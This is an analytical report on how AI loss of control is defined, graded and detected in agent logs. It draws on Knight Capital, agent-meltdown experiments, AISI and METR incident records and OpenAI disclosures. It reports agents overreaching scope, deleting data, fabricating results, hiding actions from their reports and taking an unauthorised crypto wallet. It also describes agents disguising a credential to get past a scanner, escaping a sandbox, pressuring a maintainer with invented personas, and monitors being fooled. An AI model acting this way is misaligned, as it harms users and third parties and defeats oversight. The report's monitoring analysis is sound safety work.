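| A parcel-sorting robot ignores its stop button | No: it doesn't run on a general-purpose model | No, for the same reason |

Both definitions cover only general-purpose AI, so even a serious failure by a system built only for narrow tasks can't count as a loss of control under either. A failure by an AI clerk can count even if the clerk is given only a narrow task, because it runs on a general-purpose model.

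Stix and colleagues doubt that anyone should read the Code so literally. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, one that could significantly affect the EU market and spread widely, and one firm's deleted database doesn't fit that description. This is a good argument about what the Code's drafters meant. Stix and colleagues also argue that the AI literature contains no concrete loss-of-control scenarios as small as a deleted database. That is weaker evidence, because people who write about AI disasters have little reason to describe small ones.

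US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that describes loss of control more broadly than the Code does. Its list of loss-of-control scenarios, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Taken literally, that list covers the case in which Muse suggested that Matt Robb would take $100 less than his minimum price.

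These definitions have different purposes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reserves emergency plans for catastrophes, so it adopts the wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That makes sense for a government, but a firm that used the same test would not count most of its likely AI failures as losses of control.

### Active and passive loss

In an active loss of control, an AI system gets around or opposes human oversight. Uuk and colleagues note that such behaviour may be unintended or come from deliberate design choices. In a passive loss, people hand important decisions to AI systems, because they trust the systems or competition pushes them to, and stop exercising meaningful oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its chapter on loss of control to the active kind, while the Singapore document includes both.

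The loss of control would be active if the invoice clerk concealed payments from its supervisor. It would be passive if the supervisor approved 400 payments a day without reading them, even if the clerk broke no rules and every payment was correct.

It is hard to say when a passive loss happens. The supervisor could start reading the payments again, until there are too many to read or nobody at the firm remembers how to check an invoice. Stix and colleagues describe loss of control as a potentially "creeping problem" for this reason, although they leave the gradual disempowerment of humanity out of their scheme because it is too uncertain to measure.

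### Grading the damage

Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, propose three grades:

- Deviation: an event causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control: an event causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: the harm is total and permanent, as in human extinction.

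The grades depend on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI system from doing more damage and stopping any harmful process it has already started. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to halting a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up.

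They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four were strict, and the cheapest would cost about $30 billion. They turned each cost into a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

A loss of $1,000 scores about 20 on this scale. The line between deviation and bounded loss is at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. Stix and colleagues based that threshold on a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. They adjusted the $1 billion for inflation.

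The choice of threshold matters a lot. Stix and colleagues chose the highest one available, but the same assessment used $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. They also used the same cost estimate for both axes, so all 12 scenarios lie on a single diagonal line. In principle, the scheme can distinguish a system that ruins a company in an hour and then switches off (severe but hardly persistent) from a program that keeps emailing one person and can't be stopped (persistent but trivial), but the dollar scores can't show that difference. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost may not be a perfect measure and invite others to find a better one.

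They class the Replit deletion as a deviation, along with a purchase by an OpenAI agent whose user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The sale of Robb's keyboard and the emptying of Lemos's database belong in the same grade.

A narrow worker would need a more sensitive job to do much more damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three relevant factors: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it is allowed to do. None of these depends on the worker's intelligence. A simple program with authority over a power grid could probably do more than $1.4 billion of damage. A fault in one popular model could also affect thousands of clerks at once.

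Persistence is harder to achieve. An AI invoice clerk that stops when somebody disables its account can't do harm for long. To keep going, it would need abilities such as deceiving its overseers, disabling monitoring or copying itself to other computers. A chess engine has none of these abilities, but a clerk has whichever ones its underlying model has. Evidence up to February 2026 showed only rudimentary forms of them, in laboratories. People can also create persistence by making a system too essential to switch off. Strict loss of control would require the end of humanity, and it's hard to see how a clerk could cause that while it was only processing invoices.

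In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was an active loss of control, and it meets the Code's definition, read literally. It does not meet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition if OpenAI could regain control without extreme cost. Stix and colleagues' scheme would classify it as a deviation unless the costs exceeded $1.4 billion, though that term understates the seriousness of the break-in.

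### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Machines can get out of control without any intelligence. Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" in the car industry can mean a twisting motion that takes a vehicle off the driver's intended path. An expensive case involved Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the events of 1 August 2012 in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

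The machine was an order router called SMARS. It took a customer's order, known as a parent order, and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues to fill it.

The trouble began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

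In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on its eight SMARS servers, to take part in a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending Knight staff emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

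When trading began, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused switch turned on Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it received no signal to stop. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new positions had come from. Their main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

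They looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made things worse, because those servers then ran Power Peg as well.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it hadn't meant to sell. It lost over $460 million, and within a year it had combined with another company. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident.

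SMARS was built for a narrow task and ran exactly as programmed. The failure began as a human error and became a loss of control when staff could see that something was wrong but couldn't correct it, and had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router. The terms "active" and "passive" don't describe this well, since the router opposed nobody and the staff were trying to intervene. The case fits better with Chin and colleagues' point that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

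Knight's loss scores 59 on Stix and colleagues' scale, just below the threshold of 62, so it counts as a deviation even after adjusting for inflation. It would have been well above the $100 million threshold. A national threshold can show whether a loss was an emergency for the United States, but not whether it was one for the company, as this loss plainly was for Knight.

### Finding the fault in the loop

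Safety engineers can trace failures like Knight's using STAMP, a model of accidents that treats safety as a control problem. STPA is a technique for finding hazards based on that model. In STAMP, a controller sends commands to a process through an actuator and receives feedback through sensors. Control has failed when the system violates its safety constraints.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses four questions to locate the fault. They correspond to four ways in which the loop can fail:

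1. The feedback is correct, but the controller gives an unsafe command. Muse had Robb's minimum price and went below it.
2. The controller gives an unsafe command because its feedback is wrong or late. Lemos's project settings listed the live database as the test database, so the agent ran its cleanup there.
3. The controller gives the correct command, but something blocks it. A supervisor presses stop after the clerk's network connection has failed.
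4. The command arrives, but the process doesn't respond as expected. Summer Yue told an agent to stop deleting her emails and it carried on (assuming that her orders reached it).

Knight had an inner and an outer control loop. In the inner loop, SMARS was the controller, and it kept sending orders because it never received the feedback that the orders had been filled. In the outer loop, the staff were the controllers and SMARS was the process they controlled. Their feedback was late and confusing, so they gave a harmful command, which the servers carried out correctly. A faster way to remove code from the servers would only have let the staff make things worse sooner. Both failures are of the second type.

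The diagnosis depends on which loop the analyst looks at. Lemos's agent was the controller of the database, but it was also the process Lemos was trying to control. With Lemos as the controller, he gave a reasonable order and the agent responded in a way he didn't expect, which is the fourth type. The repair differs too, since one diagnosis leads to correcting the settings and the other to denying the agent access to the live database. Barrett and colleagues point out that a system may be dangerous even if every AI in it works exactly as its developers trained it to.

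Barrett and colleagues applied the method only to a simple loop and left groups of AI agents for later work. They also don't try to address alignment, so their analysis can show where an agent's harmful command entered the loop but not why the model produced it.

### Two older tests

STPA needs an analyst to examine each case. Industry has older definitions of control based on measurement, and some of them might suit AI workers.

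Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, defined a controlled process in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931) as one whose future variation people can predict, at least within limits, from past experience. He used control charts to check whether a process met this definition.

Suppose the invoice clerk handles 100 invoices a day and passes an average of 10 to staff because something doesn't match. If each invoice independently has a one in ten chance of a mismatch, the standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around the average, is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. Shewhart set his limits three standard deviations either side of the average, here 1 and 19. Chance alone would put the count outside those limits on about one day in 500. If the clerk passes on 8 invoices on Monday and 13 on Tuesday, nobody needs to do anything, but if it passes on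 26 on Wednesday, someone should look for a particular cause, such as a supplier that has changed its invoice format.

The chart can also help identify the lucky clerk, which pays every invoice without checking. That clerk passes no invoices to staff, which is below the lower limit, so the supervisor would have a reason to investigate even if every invoice that day was correct.

Shewhart's test carries over fairly well to AI workers that do the same thing many times. It is also much less demanding than Uuk and colleagues' requirement of predictable behaviour, because the operator only has to predict a range. But a process can be in statistical control and still be bad. An AI clerk that overpays 10% of invoices every day, give or take the usual variation, passes the test. The test also works only if the future resembles the past, and it may not if the developer replaces the model or if a coding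 agent gets a different task every morning. Shewhart's control chart is also little use against rare disasters. If an agent empties a database once in 100,000 jobs, the chart may show no failures for years before the first one.

Aviation has a definition meant for sudden failures. In *Defining Commercial Transport Loss-of-Control* (2004), James Wilborn of Boeing and John Foster of NASA proposed five "envelopes", or ranges of safe flight. Each envelope uses a pair of measurements:

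- the angles at which the air meets the aircraft, vertically and from the side
- how far the aircraft is pitching and banking
- its speed and the load on its structure
- its movement in pitch, compared with the pilot's pitch control
- its movement in roll, compared with the pilot's roll control

An aircraft that leaves three or more envelopes is out of control, and one that leaves two is a borderline case. The pitch and roll comparisons are the most relevant to AI workers because they measure whether the aircraft is doing what the pilot commands.

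An operator could set similar limits for the invoice clerk, covering the money it pays out in an hour, the records it deletes, the systems it contacts, the size of its largest payment and how quickly it obeys a correction. But the rule about counting envelopes wouldn't work for the clerk. Lemos's agent would have broken only the limit on deleted records, yet it emptied the database. A good clerk might break two or three limits on a busy day at the end of the month. Aircraft limits are based on physics and long experience of flight, and nobody has comparable knowledge about clerks.

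A single limit can still be useful if crossing it stops the machine. Knight's $2 million account limit was far below the billions of dollars in shares that SMARS bought, and it would probably have kept the loss small if Knight had connected it to the router.

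## Behaviour that shows a system acting outside its instructions

If loss of control shows in behaviour, as rlsj held, a supervisor needs to know which behaviour to look for. The invoice clerk's log can record every file the clerk opened, message it sent and command it ran, but not what it was "trying" to do.

Seven kinds of entry in such a log are worth checking. They appear below roughly in the order a job that goes wrong might produce them, and each has innocent explanations that the supervisor should rule out. Some of those explanations come from a codebook in *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), written for an experiment on agents that run into errors. Several of the real cases come from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which collects users' reports from the social network X.

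1. Touching resources the task does not need. The agent opens files, accounts or websites that have no part in the job. The clerk's log might show it reading personnel records on a day when it had only invoices to match. It may have been looking for a misfiled invoice, and listing the contents of a folder is a normal way to look. Opening the unrelated files is harder to explain.
2. Carrying on after a refusal or an error. Something turns the agent away, and it tries to reach the same end by another route. The log shows a refusal followed by a string of different attempts. A single retry means little, because networks often fail for a moment and recover.
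3. Widening its own access. The agent gives itself rights that the operator withheld, or borrows somebody else's. In one case from X, a coding agent with permission only to read some files changed a settings file so that it could write to them too. Look for altered permissions, new keys and commands run with an administrator's rights. But check the set-up first, since operators sometimes leave those rights switched on so that an agent can install software.
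4. Contacting third parties. The agent writes to somebody outside the job, or collects a stranger's contact details in order to do so. The trace is an outgoing message to an address that appears nowhere in the task. A clerk that queries an invoice with the supplier who sent it may only be doing its work.
5. Ignoring a stop order. The agent keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. One user asked an agent to fetch a verification code. It ignored repeated orders to stop and used his email address to sign up for a new email service. The times in the log matter here, because a command may already have been running when the order arrived, or the order may never have reached the agent.
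6. Continuing after the task is done. The agent delivers its result and goes on working, or leaves behind accounts, notes or scheduled jobs that nobody requested. Tidying up afterwards is good practice. Lemos's agent was tidying up when it emptied his database, though, so a supervisor should still check what the tidying touched.
7. Reporting falsely or leaving things out. The agent's account of the job doesn't match the log. Another coding agent on X repeatedly claimed to have fixed a faulty dashboard, then made up data so that the dashboard seemed to work. A model can also be honestly wrong, in the sense that nothing in the log contradicted its claim when it made it, and every summary omits something.

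A single sign is rarely strong evidence, and its meaning can depend on the operator's instructions. Reading personnel records is suspicious if an agent was told to process invoices, but expected if it was told to run payroll. False reporting deserves particular attention because it can hide the other six signs from an operator who reads only the agent's summary.

### The missing web page

Jha and colleagues saw several of these signs in one trial run while setting up their experiment. They asked an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to open a text file on a researcher's website. The file did not exist, so the agent received a 404 error, the standard reply for a missing page.

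The agent wrote a program to try other addresses on the site. It turned next to search engines, which temporarily blocked it, and to an archive of old web pages. Then it found the researcher's account on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It wrote a second program to collect every text file in the account, then read them all.

One of those files was a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. Nobody had attacked the agent or asked it for anything dangerous, but OpenAI's safeguards flagged and blocked the account it was using, and the billing contact received a report. The university's administration and campus security later became involved.

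It's hard to say at which step this became overreach. If a link looks mistyped, a helpful assistant might well try another spelling, and the agent seems to have read only public material. But the user had asked for one file, and gathering all the text files a person has ever put on GitHub is a different job. The agent could have stopped at the error and told the user the page was missing.

Jha and colleagues call this an "accidental meltdown", meaning unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to an ordinary error, without hostile input. To measure how often it happens, they built a sealed-off environment that could simulate seven such errors. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent did something they classed as medium or high severity.

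| What the user asked for | What went wrong | Runs with a medium or severe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Findings from a data file on the web | The site refused because it had received too many requests | 91.7% |
| A value from a protected local file | Reading the file required an administrator's rights | 89.4% |
| A summary of a local file | The file wasn't there | 80.6% |
| A summary of a local file | The agent lacked permission to read it | 80.0% |
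| Findings from a data file on a researcher's website | The page was missing | 69.5% |
| Details from a web page | Only part of the page loaded | 14.4% |
| The result of running a program | Software that the program relied on was missing | 10.6% |

The missing page accounts for 840 of these runs and each of the other errors for 180. The runs used four agent systems: Magentic-One, HAL Generalist Agent, Claw Code and OpenAI's Codex. The models were six of OpenAI's, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, plus Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.20. Another 80 runs tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in its Claude Code system, on four of the errors. Of the 2,000 runs with errors in total, 1,297 (65%) contained at least one medium or severe behaviour, with an average of two per affected run.

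The comparison with error-free runs is the best part of the design. Jha and colleagues gave the same agents the same tasks without the errors and graded 406 successful runs in the same way. They found one behaviour of medium severity and no severe ones. The rate was 0.41 harmful steps per thousand without errors and 66.8 with them, a ratio of about 160. Including only successful runs makes the error-free results look slightly better, but it can't explain a gap that large.

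### Thirteen behaviours

To describe what the agents did, Jha and colleagues sorted it into 13 behaviours in five groups.

| Group | Behaviours | Nearest signs |
|---|---|---|
| Scope overreach | Probing the local computer; probing the web for hidden or alternative copies; reading unrelated local files; showing the user personal data gathered online | Touching unneeded resources; carrying on after an error |
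| Misleading reporting | Making false or unsupported claims | Reporting falsely |
| Unauthorised outreach | Contacting third parties, or preparing to | Contacting third parties |
| Boundary subversion | Advising the user to weaken security; getting round a website's limits; using higher privileges; changing access permissions; weakening the security of a web connection | Carrying on after a refusal; widening access |
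| Unauthorised access and disclosure | Trying to read protected files; revealing private content | Touching unneeded resources |

The scheme has no category for ignoring a stop order, since nobody in the experiment gave one. It also has none for continuing after the task is done, and most of these tasks could never be finished. The nearest case came from Claude Code, in a mode that keeps the agent working until it meets a goal. The agent had looked for a data file that never existed, found that something was blocking its access to the site, and halted. The mode made it continue, and the agent got round the block and saved the method in notes that later sessions could read. Its final answer mentioned getting round the block but not the notes.

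Agents left about half of all the medium and severe behaviours out of their final reports. That figure includes some that an agent planned but never attempted, which it had less reason to mention. Of the behaviours that agents carried out, 41% went unreported. This figure is more worrying for a supervisor because those behaviours affected somebody's files or website.

Giving the model more time to reason didn't help. Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort and saw meltdowns at all of them. Three behaviours generally became more common with more effort: getting round websites' limits, using higher privileges and weakening secure connections. In OpenAI's models, five of the 13 behaviours also became steadily more common as the models became more capable, though there were fewer runs on models other than GPT-5.

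The scaffolding, which is the software around the model, made a large difference. All the runs used GPT-5, but Codex produced 94 of the 110 false or unsupported claims, and HAL produced 111 of the 192 cases of outreach. An operator who changes only the scaffolding may therefore have to watch for different signs.

Pan and colleagues found that most deployed systems use short runs. Limiting run length could prevent some meltdowns, but it would also stop some runs that would have succeeded. In a preliminary analysis, Jha and colleagues estimated that a ten-step limit would have prevented only 20% of the meltdowns and cut short 11% of the successful error-free runs. A three-step limit would have prevented 70% of the meltdowns but cut short half the successful runs.

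### What the 65% means

The figure depends partly on what counts as bad behaviour. In the protected-file task, the user asked for a value in a file, and the machine would let the agent use administrator rights without a password. Using those rights to return the value counted as a severe behaviour under the codebook. Many people who ask what a file on their own computer contains would be glad of the answer, although this file was protected and the agent never asked for permission. Another agent did something very different with the same task. It never opened the file, but used its administrator rights to print many private settings, which happened to include the value and the researchers' own key to OpenAI's service.

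A language model did the grading and agreed with human experts on 96.5% of behaviour labels and 89.2% of severity labels, so it seems to have applied the codebook consistently. Ordinary users might still label the same behaviour or its severity differently.

The design also can't show how often agents melt down in ordinary use, because every one of the 2,000 runs contained an error. The rate in ordinary use would be roughly

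share of jobs that hit such an error × share of those jobs that melt down

If 2% of a firm's jobs hit an error (a made-up figure) and 65% of those melted down, about 1.3% of all its jobs would melt down. A real firm would also have a different mix of errors. If every error were caused by missing software, the share of those jobs that melted down would be nearer 11% than 65%. The tested agents also had nobody to ask for help, and some had full access to the machine's files and commands. Jha and colleagues argue that many people run such agents this way, but a firm that follows least privilege, giving agents only the access they need, does not.

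They describe their results as a lower bound on what can happen in the real world. That's fair for the kinds of behaviour, since more errors would probably reveal more kinds, but the results don't set an upper or lower limit on how often the behaviour occurs.

### Overreach when the task was possible

Most of these agents had jobs that they couldn't properly finish. Evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes it less likely that impossible tasks cause overreach and that operators could avoid it by setting achievable ones.

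AISI's *Incident Report* covers a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. The agents were supposed to solve a challenge on a simulated network, but in ten runs they also acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, carried out 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in 35, carried out the other two in a single run.

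In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

In a number of runs, a configuration mistake led the agents to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the rules. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. But in some runs an agent overreached even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended, so fixing the impossible tasks would probably have reduced the overreach but not stopped it.

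In this unusual setting, AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters, and the exercise called for hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI hadn't previously thought such an instruction necessary. AISI remains unsure how much of the agents' behaviour reflected a belief that everything they met was part of the test. The runs also weren't independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The rate of ten runs out of 122 is therefore a poor guide to how often an AI agent doing clerical work would do anything similar.

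Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and that they didn't break out of their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which they ran. In the terms used here, they stayed within their permissions but went far beyond their instruction. A supervisor who watched only for sandbox escapes would have seen nothing wrong. After about three days of unsanctioned activity, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

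### Permitted steps and a forbidden result

Watching for forbidden actions can also miss a breach made up of permitted actions, even when no hackers or malicious code are involved. Suppose the invoice clerk may make payments of up to $1,000 without approval, and it settles a $3,000 invoice in four payments of $750. Each payment is allowed, but together they come to three times the limit.

A check that looks at one payment at a time can't detect this, because each payment is acceptable on its own. To stop anyone from paying out more than $1,000 in ten parts, the check would have to lower its limit to $100 per payment, and a person would then have to approve most of the honest invoices. A check that keeps a running total for each invoice catches the clerk at the second payment, when the total reaches $1,500.

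The same thing can happen with information. Muse had permission to read Matt Robb's pickup address and to message buyers. Neither permission is alarming by itself, but Muse used one after the other and gave a stranger Robb's home address.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one task, the model tried to retrieve successful solutions that other systems had submitted, even though these were private. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential in the model's command. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer detected it. According to OpenAI, each step could look acceptable by itself, but nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

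The model wrote, in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, that it was taking these steps to get past the scanner. Anyone who read the trajectory would have seen this at once. The scanner did not detect the workaround because it checked for a particular pattern in a command and had no access to the model's explanation.

In another case, OpenAI told a model to post the results of a test only to the company's internal Slack, but the test's published rules asked participants to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted its results publicly. Confusion could explain why it followed the published rules, but the hour spent escaping the sandbox is much harder to excuse. That hour also shows why longer runs change the problem, since earlier models had met the same barrier and given up.

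OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it grows for signs that the model is getting round a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This is more general than a running total, which works only if someone has anticipated split payments. OpenAI also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained it to do better. This is another fairly innocent explanation for some of the signs, since an agent can break a rule simply because it no longer remembers the rule by the hundredth step.

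To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and that the cases they missed were all of low severity. It doesn't give the numbers, and it judged the severity itself. In one missed case, the model explored other live machines and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees, without good reason and without success. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect.

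That last case could reasonably have received a higher grade, because Jha and colleagues' general rule is to rate a broad or risky action as medium even if something blocks it. The rule makes sense for a supervisor, who wants to know what the agent will do next time, when the command may not time out.

### Two collections of incidents

Experiments and company tests can show that the signs occur. Two collections made in 2026 give a rough idea of which signs appear outside those settings, though neither shows how often they occur.

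In June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, gathered them for its 2026 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR chose 18 of the cases as the most interesting from a larger number in its own tests of what models can do. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies reported the remaining two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

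METR's *Progress Report* (2026) scores each case on two axes. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the intended scope, such as by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources not meant for it. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. The word "knowingly" makes this definition of overreach narrower than the one used here. Lemos's agent went well beyond its task, but nothing in his account suggests that it had identified the database as the live one.

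Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all the cases if someone had applied it.

This supports rlsj's claim that behaviour will show a loss of control, but less strongly than it seems to. An agent that had successfully wiped its logs would be unlikely to appear in a list compiled largely from logs, and METR acknowledges that there may be much worse incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. Monitors can also fail. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading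 the researcher's notes. A model that has to reason in writing is in roughly the same position as a researcher whose notes are being read.

METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to complete the task or to appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This agrees with AISI's conclusion that its agents were trying to solve the exercise. A supervisor should therefore expect most overreach to look like ordinary work on the task.

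Shaffer Shane and colleagues, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, used a much broader search. They searched X for posts about AI misbehaviour that included a screenshot or a link to a conversation, and collected about 3.4 million from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. One language model reduced these to 183,420 possible reports, and another scored each report from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored 5 or more.

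They call these incidents "scheming-related". Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the developer or user intends, but "scheming-related" also covers open disobedience. Nearly three quarters of the incidents, 516, scored exactly 5. A score of 5 means the screenshot suggests something worse than a mundane error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there is some doubt about credibility. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice.

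The number of credible incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while possible reports of such behaviour rose by a factor of only 1.7. About 2 in every 1,000 possible reports contained a credible incident at the start, and about 6 in every 1,000 at the end. This is evidence that the rise was not simply due to people talking about the subject more.

The increase in incidents doesn't show that agents became worse behaved. Developers released several new agents and models in those months, including the popular OpenClaw. If five times as many agents were at work, and each misbehaved as often as before, incidents would also have risen about fivefold. To tell whether behaviour worsened, Shaffer Shane and colleagues would need to know how many jobs agents did without incident, which they can't learn from X. They acknowledge this, and add that reporting habits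 may have changed too.

Posts on X are also an unrepresentative sample of AI misbehaviour. The site's users include many programmers and AI enthusiasts, who post dramatic failures and have the skill to recognise odd ones. A company's accounts department is unlikely to publish its logs. Screenshots can be faked, and a person may leave out the instruction that explains the system's behaviour. Some of these problems raise the count and others lower it, so the true number could be far higher than 698 even if some of the 698 are wrong.

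The most damaging incidents often involved the least cunning. A user of Google's Antigravity coding system asked it to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on one of his drives, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that poor understanding of instructions may explain such losses better than any hidden goal.

### Seven indicators from the intelligence world

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has drawn up a different list of seven indicators. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to warn of attacks. An indicator is something to watch for, such as a build-up of military equipment, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. The table lists these indicators beside the signs in this section.

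| IST's indicator | Meaning | Nearest sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to pursue the right ones | Reporting falsely |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | Contacting third parties, in some cases |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | Reporting falsely |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Ignoring a stop order |
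| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining tools, access or help beyond what the system is allowed | Touching unneeded resources; widening access |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that gave the right results only in training | None |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less accurate or less compliant | None |

Because the list of signs was made from log entries, it has no match for two of the indicators, drift and goal misgeneralisation. Drift appears only when someone compares many jobs over time, as Shewhart's control charts do. Goal misgeneralisation can leave nothing odd in a log. In IST's example, a chatbot learns to please users because agreeing with them earned it high ratings in training. It then tells people what they want to hear, and each action is within its job.

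IST's list has no separate category for continuing after an error, which caused much of what Jha and colleagues saw. IST wrote the list with national security in mind, and it concentrates on the system's goals and strategies, which a supervisor can't read directly from a log. Unauthorised resource acquisition is the easiest of the seven categories to use, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues tie it to specific traces: unusual requests for permission, unexpected network connections and attempts to send data out.

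The Replit deletion shows why the other cases are hard to interpret. The coding assistant created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the original data. Both are clear cases of false reporting. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also find "rudimentary self-preservation logic", because they think the assistant hid its mistake to avoid correction or shutdown. That's possible, but the model could have produced the same records merely because the task seemed to call for that kind of data.

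The interpretation affects how serious the incident appears. IST grades the overall danger from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, at which people's means of control have fundamentally failed. A single case that combines three or more indicators is one sign of level 4. But scheming, deception and self-preservation overlap so much that one lie about a deleted database could count as all three. If the supervisor counts acts instead, the case contains a forbidden deletion, invented records and a false statement about recovery, and the supervisor can check each against the log.

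## Why the signs can be late, missing or misread

rlsj's claim that a loss of control would show in behaviour takes three things for granted. Somebody has to see the behaviour. That person has to know what the operator ordered and wanted, since otherwise it is just activity. And the person has to look while there's still time to do something about it. A foreman standing beside a labourer meets all three conditions without trying. An operator with 10,000 automated jobs running overnight may meet none of them.

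### Ninety-one days

In October 2026 OpenAI published four cases from June in which its agents had acted without authorisation. It had discovered three of them only in August or September, according to the Romanian news site Financiarul.

On 26 June, an internal model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a trading prototype and had to install software on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network. This costs a small fee in test coins, which have no monetary value, but the model couldn't obtain any in the normal way. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* recounts that the model found a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use and spent some of the coins in it. Before doing so, it wrote a note asking whether this was ethical, and answered that the funds were "effectively abandoned". It left the source of the coins out of its final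 report. OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, 91 days later.

The lack of damage may help explain the delay. Matt Robb heard about his keyboard sale the same night because the buyer gave him a bad rating, and Bruno Lemos's empty database was hard to miss. But the owner of a wallet full of worthless coins has little reason to check it. An agent that takes something without breaking anything may never cause a complaint, so known incidents probably overrepresent those that caused obvious problems.

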